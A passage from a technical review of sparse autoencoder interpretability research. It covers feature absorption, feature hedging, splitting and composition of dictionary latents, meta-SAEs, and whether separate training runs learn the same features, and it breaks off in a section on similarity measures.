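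Absorption may also interfere with attempts to change what a model does. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the latent for a different one. With the best dictionaries, on layers 7 to 9, the model often named the new letter, but its answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because the word's own latent would still carry the correct letter, but the experiment didn't test whether absorption was the cause.

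### Counting absorbed tokens

Chanin and colleagues turned the case of "short" into a measurement that they could repeat for every letter and dictionary:

1. Train a linear probe to recognise the letter.
2. Find the letter's main latent, or its main latents if it has split, with the same *k*-sparse probes that measure splitting.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
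4. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each latent.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.
6. Divide the estimated number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The cosine threshold is so low that about one in nine random directions would pass it in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space. The researchers describe it as a filter that takes little compute and rely on the ablation as the real test. But the metric doesn't repeat the second ablation from the "short" case, so it may count some tokens as absorption when the specific latent matters because it identifies the word.

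They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. It also appeared in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The effect of dictionary size makes sense because a larger dictionary has room for more latents devoted to single words, and each of these can absorb the feature for a letter. Lowering L0 leaves fewer latents active at once, which increases the pressure to merge features.

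### Letter latents compared with probes

No dictionary had letter latents that matched the linear probes' F1 scores. For each of the 26 letters, Chanin and colleagues compared the probe with the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They treated each latent as a detector of its letter, so the S latent's failure to activate on "short" lowers its recall.

With a low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. With a high L0, they missed few of the right tokens but fired on many wrong ones. Average scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. But a rare letter such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available, so a setting that suits one feature may be wrong for another in the same dictionary.

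Unlike the SAEs, the probes had the advantage of learning from labels. But the probes' success still shows that one direction in the activation vector is enough to recognise the letter, so missing information in the layer can't explain most of the gap.

Absorption explains a varying share of the tokens that a letter's latent misses. Zhang and colleagues repeated the first-letter test on 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In fairly sparse TopK dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, absorption accounted for 50% to 71% of the missed tokens. Over all 36 SAEs, the figure was only 19%. Some of the sparsest ReLU dictionaries had no proper latent for a letter. The model also seems to represent the first letter of some foreign words weakly. Of 243 Indonesian verbs with the prefix *meN-* that the probe recognised and the M latent missed, only six were cases of absorption.

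### Dictionaries that are too narrow

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that narrow dictionaries, which may have less absorption, have the opposite problem, called *feature hedging*. A dictionary without enough latents for two correlated features tends to mix part of one into the latent for the other.

Their simplest example uses a parent and child with the same frequencies as before, 25% and 5%, but gives the SAE only one latent. Ideally, this latent would represent the parent and ignore the child. Suppose that we tilt its direction by an angle $\varphi$ from the parent towards the child, and that the encoder and decoder share this direction. Leaving aside the biases and the sparsity penalty, an input that contains only the parent then has a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$, and one that contains both has an error of $1-\sin 2\varphi$. The average error is

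$$0.20\,\sin^2\varphi+0.05\,(1-\sin 2\varphi).$$

Without any tilt, the error is 0.05. A small tilt adds an error proportional to $\varphi^2$ on the common inputs but removes one proportional to $\varphi$ on the rare ones, so some tilt always helps. The error is smallest, about 0.038, at an angle of 13 degrees. At that angle the latent contains about 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, close to the ratio of roughly a quarter in the trained SAE.

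A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When the second feature was less likely to occur if the first was present, the latent included a negative component of the second. When the two were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. When they were independent, the latent contained none of the second feature.

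To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training both the expanded SAE and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, the old decoder directions should move along the new ones. The researchers subtracted the movement along 64 random directions as a baseline. On Gemma 2 2B, they tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above the baseline in the largest dictionary. L0 affected hedging much less than dictionary size did.

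For example, in a dictionary of 8,192 latents, a single added latent came to fire on the code that attaches style sheets to web pages. Among the old latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such code, lost the most along the new latent's direction.

The random baseline is fairly weak, though. Trained latents and any movement of the old latents both tend to point in directions in which the data vary, so they could overlap more than random directions would even without hedging. The small amount of measured hedging left at 65,536 latents is therefore less convincing than the steep rise in small dictionaries.

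When features are merely correlated, a larger dictionary solves the problem. In the toy experiments, an SAE with a latent for each feature recovered them correctly. But no dictionary size works for a parent and child. With one latent, the SAE mixes some of the child into the parent, and with two, the parent's latent doesn't activate when the child is present. *Feature Hedging* argues that real dictionaries almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, and that most features are correlated with others. If so, a single dictionary will show absorption where it has latents for the specific cases and hedging where it doesn't. The choice of size then depends on which error does less harm for the intended use.

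Adjusting L0 instead involves a similar compromise. As L0 rose in the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a parent's latent fired on 41% of a child latent's tokens, then 91%, then 99%, but by the last stage it had become polysemantic. Other designs, such as *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), build the hierarchy into the dictionary instead of looking for a better size.

A strong enough penalty on the number of active latents can also make specific latents uneconomical. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, but here the general direction survives and the specific ones disappear. Suppose that an input contains $k$ members of a family, such as several fruits, and that each has a component of its own of size $\alpha$ besides the direction they all share. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, representing every member costs $\lambda k$.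 Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus the lost detail, $\alpha^2 k$. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

*HiPACE* reports that this boundary predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings tested. For a single fruit, the right-hand side is infinite, so the family latent never gives the lower loss. This kind of collapse can therefore happen only when several members of the family are present at once.

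### Beyond first letters

Absorption might be unusually severe for spelling, because every token has exactly one first letter and a dictionary may have thousands of word latents that could absorb the first-letter feature. But the incentive to merge applies to any general feature that always accompanies a more specific one.

There is less direct evidence of absorption for concepts other than spelling. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) gave each latent a group of directions instead of one. They found less absorption than in ordinary SAEs in both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In GPT-2, they also found less absorption for families of concepts, but reconstruction was worse. The comparison implies that ordinary SAEs show absorption outside spelling too.

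Zhang and colleagues found that lists of words such as weekdays and months often had their own latents, but in 60% of cases the list's latent did not lie inside the latent for the larger group, such as "time". For random sets of words of the same size, this happened 13% of the time. A weekday latent that fires in place of a time latent would produce this result, but without ablations it's unclear whether the weekday latents carry the general content. Firing patterns alone can also mislead in the other direction. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" that appeared to be a child of a time latent because the time latent was weakly active on the same tokens.

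### What the metric leaves out

The absorption rate counts a token only if the main latents are completely inactive, so it leaves out partial absorption. It also requires one latent to dominate, so it misses tokens on which two or three latents represent the letter together. And it doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, and ablating latents on the original word has little effect. For these reasons, *A is for Absorption* calls the rate a conservative estimate. It suggests looser versions that measure how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, but these don't show that the model uses the contribution.

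Zhang and colleagues found that absorption is spread over many latents, even when one dominates on each token. In a TopK dictionary with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents on average, and it took 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed tokens. Adding the latent for "short" to the one for S would therefore recover very few of the absorbed tokens.

Small differences in absorption rate between two SAEs may not mean much. SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, includes an absorption score. Chanin (2026) audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using two of its other metrics at all. The remaining metrics, including absorption, were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

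### Does the network store letters this way?

Perhaps the SAE is right, and the network stores "short" as a single unit that includes its spelling, using a general S feature only for other words. Reconstruction can't rule this out, because if "short" never occurs without S, a vector that contains two separate features is identical to one that contains a single combined feature. In the toy model, the combined description is wrong only because the researchers built the data from separate features.

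The ablations provide better evidence. The probe's direction came from many words that start with S, and the model needed the part of latent 1085 along that direction to name the letter. Later layers therefore seem to use the first letter of "short" as they do that of other S words, which is a reason to call it the same feature. Results from the encoders of TopK SAEs also support this. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens on which a specific latent fired and the parent did not. At *k* = 20, the parent's value before the TopK selection was still positive on 85% to 96% of them, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The encoder did detect something like the parent feature, but TopK kept other latents with higher values.

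The parent-and-child picture fits real dictionaries less well. In one TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. The main latent also favoured tokens with S as their second letter, so it did not exactly track whether a token starts with S. Across the 36 SAEs, only 5% of letters had a latent whose firings closely matched the letter.

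Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. They report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents lay inside its parent. That partly follows from the meaning of absorption, since an absorbing latent fires where its parent doesn't. Their stronger evidence is that about half the tokens these latents fire on don't start with the parent's letter. One latent responds to "home" and to its translations, including the German "zuhause". A latent adds the same direction every time it fires, so if this one adds "starts with H" for "home", it also adds it for "zuhause", where it is wrong. In the toy model, merging added no reconstruction error, but here the SAE either reconstructs the translations with an error or uses other latents to correct it.

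## Whether dictionary features are complete and indivisible

Canonical units must be complete and atomic, and feature splitting casts doubt on whether dictionary latents are either. Its implications depend on whether the coarse latents in a small dictionary or the fine latents in a large one are closer to the network's own features.

### Two readings of feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues leaned towards fine-grained features as the right unit, and they thought a small dictionary blurs these together. They then had to explain why a one-layer model would have hundreds of features for the word "the", such as one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics, when it could represent the word and the subject separately.

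Bricken and colleagues argued that a combined feature allows sharper predictions. With separate features, the model has to add their effects on the scores for the next token. Suppose the feature for "the" adds 2 to the score of every noun, and the physics feature adds 2 to the score of every physics word. "Photon" then gets 4, but "sandwich" and "quantised" get 2 each, although neither is likely after "the" in a physics paper. A single feature for "the" in physics can raise the score of "photon" alone. They accepted that the sparsity penalty might also produce such latents, but thought some of them reflect how the model works.

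Till argued for the opposite reading in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024). The model may have simple features, such as "the" and "mathematical prose", and a large dictionary may use its extra latents for common combinations of them, which is called *feature composition*. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This makes the representation sparser without adding any information.

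The reduction in activation is the same as in absorption. But in absorption the specific feature always implies the general one, whereas here one feature can occur without the other, as when something is blue but not square.

Till also argued that an SAE may learn common combinations before it learns rarer features. With the loss from the start of this report, $\lambda = 0.1$ and features of length 1, a latent for a pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 whenever the pair occurs. A latent for a feature that the dictionary lacks lowers it by about 0.90 whenever that feature occurs. The pair's latent therefore lowers the average loss more if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the missing feature. Concepts in ordinary text differ in frequency by much more than that, so many pairs could meet this threshold.

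Both readings predict that the latents from a split will have related meanings and similar directions, so splitting alone can't show which is right. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a result that fits Till's reading better. The paper examines how GPT-2 Small predicts which of two people in a sentence received something, and compares SAE latents with a dictionary built from labels. Features with only two possible values split into many smaller latents without a clear interpretation. If finer latents were closer to the truth, one would expect them to be interpretable.

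### Composition in a toy model

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested Till's argument on data whose features they knew. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, such as one of two colours and one of two shapes. A small network compressed the four features into two numbers, putting the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these two numbers mostly learned the four diagonals, each representing a combination of one colour and one shape. Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty rarely made them learn the individual colours and shapes instead.

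In this experiment, the two features always had equal strengths. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly, which surprised the researchers. The diagonals still take less total activation on average in that case, but only slightly. If the strengths $a$ and $b$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, latents for the true features have a total activation of $a+b$, which averages 1. Reconstructing the same point from the diagonals takes $\sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$, which averages 0.94.

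One could object that if a colour never appears without a shape, the combinations are the natural description of the data. Anders and colleagues therefore ran a version in which 75% of inputs had only one feature. By the same calculation, the average total activation is now 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the true features incur a smaller penalty. More of the SAEs learned the true features, but some still learned combinations. Training can apparently end in composed latents even when simple ones would be penalised less.

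The example is unusually favourable to composition because the SAE needs four latents whether it represents the two colours and two shapes separately or their four combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 100 latents for the combinations but only 20 for the separate features. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features once each combination was rare enough.

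They also tried a remedy Till had proposed, an extra penalty on overlapping decoder directions. It didn't help, because the four diagonals overlap no more than the four true directions do. A commenter on Till's post tried a similar penalty on a one-layer language model and found that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, at about the same L0. The penalty seems to do little harm to reconstruction, but nobody knows a real model's true directions, so the learned ones can't be checked against them.

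### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed *SAE stitching* to test whether a larger dictionary contains anything that a smaller one lacks. Two SAEs trained on the same layer have outputs in the same space, so researchers can add a latent from one directly to the other.

The basic test adds a single latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent captures something the smaller dictionary missed, and Leask and colleagues call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the latent duplicates content the smaller dictionary already captures. They call this a *reconstruction latent*, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

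The two kinds differ in degree. Suppose the latent contributes an amount $f$ along its direction on some input, and the smaller SAE's reconstruction falls short by $r$ along that direction. Adding the latent changes the squared error from $r^2$ to $(r-f)^2$, which is smaller only if $r > f/2$. A latent is therefore novel if the smaller SAE misses, on average, more than half of what the latent contributes.

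Two dictionaries have far too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions instead. They counted a latent in the larger dictionary as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below a threshold. For GPT-2 Small, they set the threshold at 0.7 after looking at which latents lowered the error. To swap reconstruction latents, they linked every pair above the threshold and exchanged each linked group as a whole.

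Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, roughly half the difference in error between the two dictionaries.

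The researchers converted the 768-latent dictionary step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Adding latents raised L0, the average number of latents active per input. Swapping usually lowered it, as one would expect if larger dictionaries represent much the same content with fewer active latents.

They also measured how well GPT-2 predicts text when each SAE's reconstructions replace the layer's activation vectors. A *recovered loss* of 1 means the model predicts text as well as with the original vectors, and 0 means it does no better than with the vectors set to zero.

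| Dictionary size | Recovered loss | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.915 | |
| 1,536 | 0.942 | 0.027 |
| 3,072 | 0.955 | 0.013 |
| 6,144 | 0.965 | 0.010 |
| 12,288 | 0.971 | 0.006 |
| 24,576 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| 49,152 | 0.978 | 0.003 |
| 98,304 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

Each doubling still helps, but less than the one before. Recovered loss looks high partly because the baseline, zeroing a layer, does so much damage. Measured against a baseline that replaces each vector with the average vector, it rises from 0.876 to 0.970.

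There is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, whichever way splitting is interpreted. Variation between training runs can't explain most of this evidence. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of latents fell below the threshold, compared with 43% when they compared the 1,536-latent dictionary with the smallest one.

However, the shortcut may overstate the number of novel latents. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold. One that combines three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. Adding latents below 0.7 one at a time did tend to lower the error, so most of the 657 probably capture something new, but some may be combinations.

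The evidence is also weaker for large dictionaries. Missing features could explain the 2% of the loss that the largest one leaves unrecovered. But the sparsity penalty makes every active latent too weak, so even a dictionary with a latent for every feature would have some error.

Stitching also worked on Gemma 2 2B, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. For this model the researchers set the threshold at 0.4, again after looking at the data. At that threshold, even an equal mix of six perpendicular directions would count as a reconstruction latent, so the proportions of novel latents in the two models aren't comparable.

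### Taking decoder directions apart

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary. Composition would produce this pattern, but one wouldn't expect it if a coarse latent simply split into finer ones. To look for composition directly, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE.

The researchers trained the meta-SAE on the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, using one direction per latent. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own, called *meta-latents*, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction, so each meta-latent helped to rebuild about 85 directions on average. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe what the latents that shared each meta-latent had in common.

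The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. The latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

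To test whether such decompositions make sense more generally, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This shows that the decompositions carry information about the latents, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. Knowing that the right one had something to do with science would often be enough. A harder test would make the model choose between similar latents, such as those for Einstein and Edison.

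The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from ordinary small SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well. Combinations of latents from a small dictionary can therefore approximate those in a large one, as Till's interpretation predicts.

The same group also trained one meta-SAE on all eight GPT-2 dictionaries. A latent for "talk" in the 24,576-latent dictionary used a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, it had split into seven latents, most of which combined the same meta-latent with others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for phrases like "let's". Similar directions appeared in several of the dictionaries, which may partly explain why a single meta-latent was enough to represent the coarse latent.

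### How much of a latent is left over

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. By comparison, the best four members of a random dictionary of this size would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But the missing 45% is a lot if latents are supposed to consist of these parts. A reconstruction that captures 55% of a direction's squared length has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with it, which barely meets the threshold used in stitching to count two latents as the same.

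The 55% also fits the view of Bricken and colleagues. If the true features lie in clusters, and the members of a large cluster have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.55, a single meta-latent at the centre explains about 55% of each member, even if no member is a combination of other features. The better evidence for composition is that one latent belongs to several groups at once. The Einstein latent shares one meta-latent with German names and another with planets, which a single cluster wouldn't produce.

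Even a perfect decomposition doesn't show which description is more basic. In the toy model with colours and shapes, each diagonal is a combination of a colour and a shape, and each colour is also a combination of two diagonals. The reason to prefer the meta-latents is economy, since 2,304 of them partly describe 49,152 latents.

Einstein is also a less clear case of composition than the blue square. Einstein was always German-born and a scientist, so the Einstein latent may have absorbed those general features. The network may well have an Einstein feature, and the latent may combine it with several general ones. The unexplained remainder could then be the most important part.

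### Whether the network uses the parts

SAE training produces the decoder directions, so decomposing them can't show by itself that the language model uses the parts separately. Testing this requires changing one part and looking at the model's output. Chanin and colleagues did this and found that Gemma 2 2B relies on the S component of the latent for "short".

The meta-SAE researchers also tried an informal experiment with GPT-2 Small. They replaced the large dictionary's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent, which made the model favour France, French, Europe and the euro when asked about Tokyo. They then replaced only some of the meta-latents, removing three of Tokyo's and adding one of Paris's, which responds to features of Romance languages. The model switched to French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

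This suggests that parts of a latent can have separate effects, but the researchers searched all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents, and some sets of facts could not be edited. Some of the successful edits are also hard to explain, such as one that used a meta-latent for words ending in "-us" to make the model place Tokyo in France. With four facts and so many combinations to try, a few of the successes could be luck.

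In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) treated decomposability as a defect and tried to reduce it by training an SAE together with a meta-SAE and penalising the SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, the correlation between when latents fire fell by 7.5% on average. Labels also became slightly more useful for telling real examples from altered ones, with the average score rising from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and replacing activation vectors with reconstructions increased the language model's loss by 3.1% instead of 2.5%.

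The improvement is small. When Levinson matched the latents of the two SAEs, the new SAE's latent scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. The examples are also mixed. In one, an ordinary SAE had a single latent for "too", which scored 0.727, while the new SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", which scored 0.681 and 0.174. The penalty was meant to produce simpler units, but here it produced more specific ones, one of which was much harder to label. On Gemma 2 9B, scores improved by 8.6%, but training hadn't finished. Levinson also concedes that representing Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary element, even if the concept can be decomposed.

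Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, interpret the meta-SAE results as a sign that dictionaries contain many redundant and composite latents. They looked for a reusable core by selecting the latents that contribute most to the language model's next-token loss. After seven rounds of training on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000 had been selected in both of the last two rounds. Each round started with the encoder directions from the previous selection and kept them fixed, so the method itself accounts for some of this overlap. It also selects the latents that most affect the output, which may not be the simplest ones.

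### A case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries can vary even if there is a single set of true features. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ features, and that the features combine in sufficiently varied ways. They then prove that no other dictionary can reproduce all the vectors with fewer features active at once. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least twice as many active on some inputs.

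The example of colours and shapes violates the theory's assumption about variety, so it is not a counterexample, even though nine latents reproduce everything in it with one active instead of two. If blue and square always occur with equal strength, every blue square lies on a single line, and one latent can point along it. If their proportions vary freely, no finite set of latents can reproduce every blue square with only one active at a time. The theory also requires every set of $K$ features to occur together, and nothing in the example is both blue and red. Whether composition is a danger therefore depends on how freely the features of real text combine.

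A second theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every true feature. Under suitable conditions, including the right number of active latents, they should recover the most common features, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary.

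The persistence of these latents is evidence that they don't split endlessly, but a common combination could also persist. A more distinctive prediction is that general features lost to splitting should return in large enough dictionaries. Peng and colleagues looked at hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, and found that the two largest dictionaries were the best at recovering every level. In some cases, a general feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then easier again, which neither simple splitting nor steadily increasing composition would predict.

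This doesn't contradict Dorrell's result that a general latent can't coexist with a specific one that fires only when the general one does. His result concerns SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation, while the theory of Peng and colleagues only limits how many latents can be active. If that limit is high enough for all the features present, none of them has to be merged.

The number of latents active on each token (L0) may matter as much as dictionary size. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is either too low or too high, and that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low. The dictionary that Leask and colleagues decomposed averaged 42 active latents. If GPT-2 represents more features than that on a typical token, the SAE would have had to merge some of them, whatever its size. Their dictionaries with 3,072 or more latents all had an L0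 between 42 and 44, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of a low L0.

The meta-SAE result is still a good reason not to assume that a latent with a clear label is indivisible. EleutherAI also takes it as a sign that the latents an SAE learns are somewhat arbitrary, which is relevant to whether a dictionary is unique. But the result is weaker evidence that the network has no indivisible features, since an SAE with the wrong L0 could merge such features. Training meta-SAEs on dictionaries of the same size but different L0 would help show how much of the composition comes from the choice of L0.

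## Whether separate training runs find the same features

Canonical units also have to be unique, so two SAEs trained with the same settings should learn the same dictionary. A number called the *seed* determines an SAE's random starting weights. If researchers change only the seed, the language model, data and dictionary size stay the same, so any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the method and not the model.

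### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

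Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a match in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would have no match in all eight. Some latents must therefore be far more reproducible than others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction (a similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than 42%, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model and the place in the network were different, and the test ignored the encoder.

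The study also compared different kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). Latents labelled "stable" reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and those labelled "unstable" reappeared in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
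| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, and less agreement as *k* or the dictionary size increased. If two latents always fire together, a TopK SAE can often replace their directions with another pair in the same plane and reconstruct the data equally well. The ReLU SAEs' penalty on total activation probably increases agreement because it is lowest for the pair that needs the least activation.

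*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94% of latents in a dictionary of the same size. According to Paulo and Belrose, these studies used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, which may be why the seed seemed to matter little. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may be weak evidence that different seeds find the same features.

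Latents without a close match can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose take such cases as evidence that a single run misses some interpretable features. They chose this example for its high score, though, and the other SAE might represent the same citations with several latents.

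Unstable latents tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones because these fire less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Labels for unstable latents also used the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (39% versus 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%).

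### Evidence for agreement

Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that similar latents appear even in different models. They trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, and a dictionary of 4,096 latents on each. They then matched each latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other whose activations on the same text correlated best with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. This is a harder test than changing only the SAE's seed, because the models themselves could have learned different features.

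Bricken and colleagues also recognised latents from other research, including ones for base64, German and French. Finding the same latents with different models and methods suggests that they are more than an accident of one training run. But the transformers they compared had the same architecture and training data, which they call the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. Half the latents also matched less closely than the median correlation of 0.72.

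Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about whether separate training runs find the same features. They propose reporting a consistency score, which matches the latents from two runs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity between their decoder directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80. Random directions in a space of this size would score only about 0.15, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But the researchers tried various settings for each type of SAE and kept the most consistent, so settings chosen for other reasons may score lower.

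An average similarity of 0.80 can also come from many near-perfect matches and a minority of poor ones, the kind of split that Paulo and Belrose found. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest. Song and colleagues had a language model compare the labels of matched latents on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 (83% of the total) scored 8.3 on average, and the least similar pairs scored 1.7.

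Unlike the two seed studies, Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs. Their ReLU SAE had more latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered its average consistency. The ReLU SAE also did much worse in an experiment with 16 known features in eight dimensions, where its similarity to the true features was 0.63, compared with 0.97 for TopK. The 0.63 may be close to chance, because the nearest of 16 random directions in eight dimensions typically has an absolute similarity of about 0.68 to a given direction, and requiring one-to-one matches lowers the average somewhat.

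To test whether SAEs agree only because they are trained on the same text, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer latents were stable across seeds than with the trained model, so the agreement depends on something GPT-2 learned. Labels for the random model's latents could still score well, so a good label is not evidence that a latent would reappear with another seed.

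Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the latents are right, since every run can have the same error. In the toy model of absorption, merging the child feature with its parent lowers the loss, so changing the seed doesn't prevent it. Lowering *k* made TopK latents more reproducible in the table above, but it also favors merging features.

### Three meanings of "the same"

All these figures depend on how researchers decide that two latents match. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three measures. For latents $j$ and $k$, let $d_j$ and $d_k$ be the directions they write, both of length one, and $f_j$ and $f_k$ their activations. Let $e_j$ and $e_k$ be the changes in the model's output when researchers ablate each latent. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs, the measures are:

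$$\text{decoder similarity}=d_j\cdot d_k$$

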